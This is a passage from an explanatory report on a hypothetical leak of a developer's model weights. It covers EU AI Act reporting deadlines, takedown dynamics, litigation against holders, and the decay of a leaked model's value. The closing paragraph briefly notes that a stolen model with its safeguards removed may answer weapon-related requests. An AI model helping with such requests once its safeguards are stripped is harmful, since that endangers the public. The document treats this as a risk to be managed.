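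The EU's code is stricter. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, separately from deaths, which have a 10-day deadline. If Larkfield signed the code and counts from the canary's alarm, its first report is due on Thursday. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

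The duty to report a leak is less clear for a developer that hasn't signed the code. The AI Act requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay, but defines them by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so the developer could argue that a leak alone doesn't qualify. It is also unclear whether a leak caused by an employee's mistake must be reported. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* lists "accidental model leakage" among the things that security must consider, but a recital explains the law and doesn't create a duty to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open. A developer that is unsure whether it must report a leak has little to lose by doing so.

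### After copies circulate

Takedown requests can slow the spread. Suppose each public link leads on average to *r* new links before the site removes it. If *r* is below 1, the chain ends after about 1/(1 − *r*) links. If *r* is 0.8 and each link is downloaded 200 times, 5 links give 1,000 people the file. If faster requests lower *r* to 0.5, 2 links give 400 people the file. Larkfield has prevented 600 downloads, but those 400 people still have the file. Meta's experience with LLaMA suggests that *r* is hard to keep below 1 once people share a file directly with each other.

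Larkfield can also sue holders it can identify. The best target is a company that has built a product on the file, because it has money to pay damages and a court can order it to stop offering the product. Comparing the product's parameters with those in the file can supply the evidence. The court can also order the company to delete the file, but nobody can verify that it kept no copy.

A leaked model loses value as newer models come out, at least for people who can use the newer ones instead. A business would rather pay for next year's model than run a stolen one that is a year behind. Someone who wants help with a weapon may still prefer the stolen model, because with its safeguards removed it will answer requests that newer closed models may refuse. It remains attractive to that person until an openly published model can do the same things.
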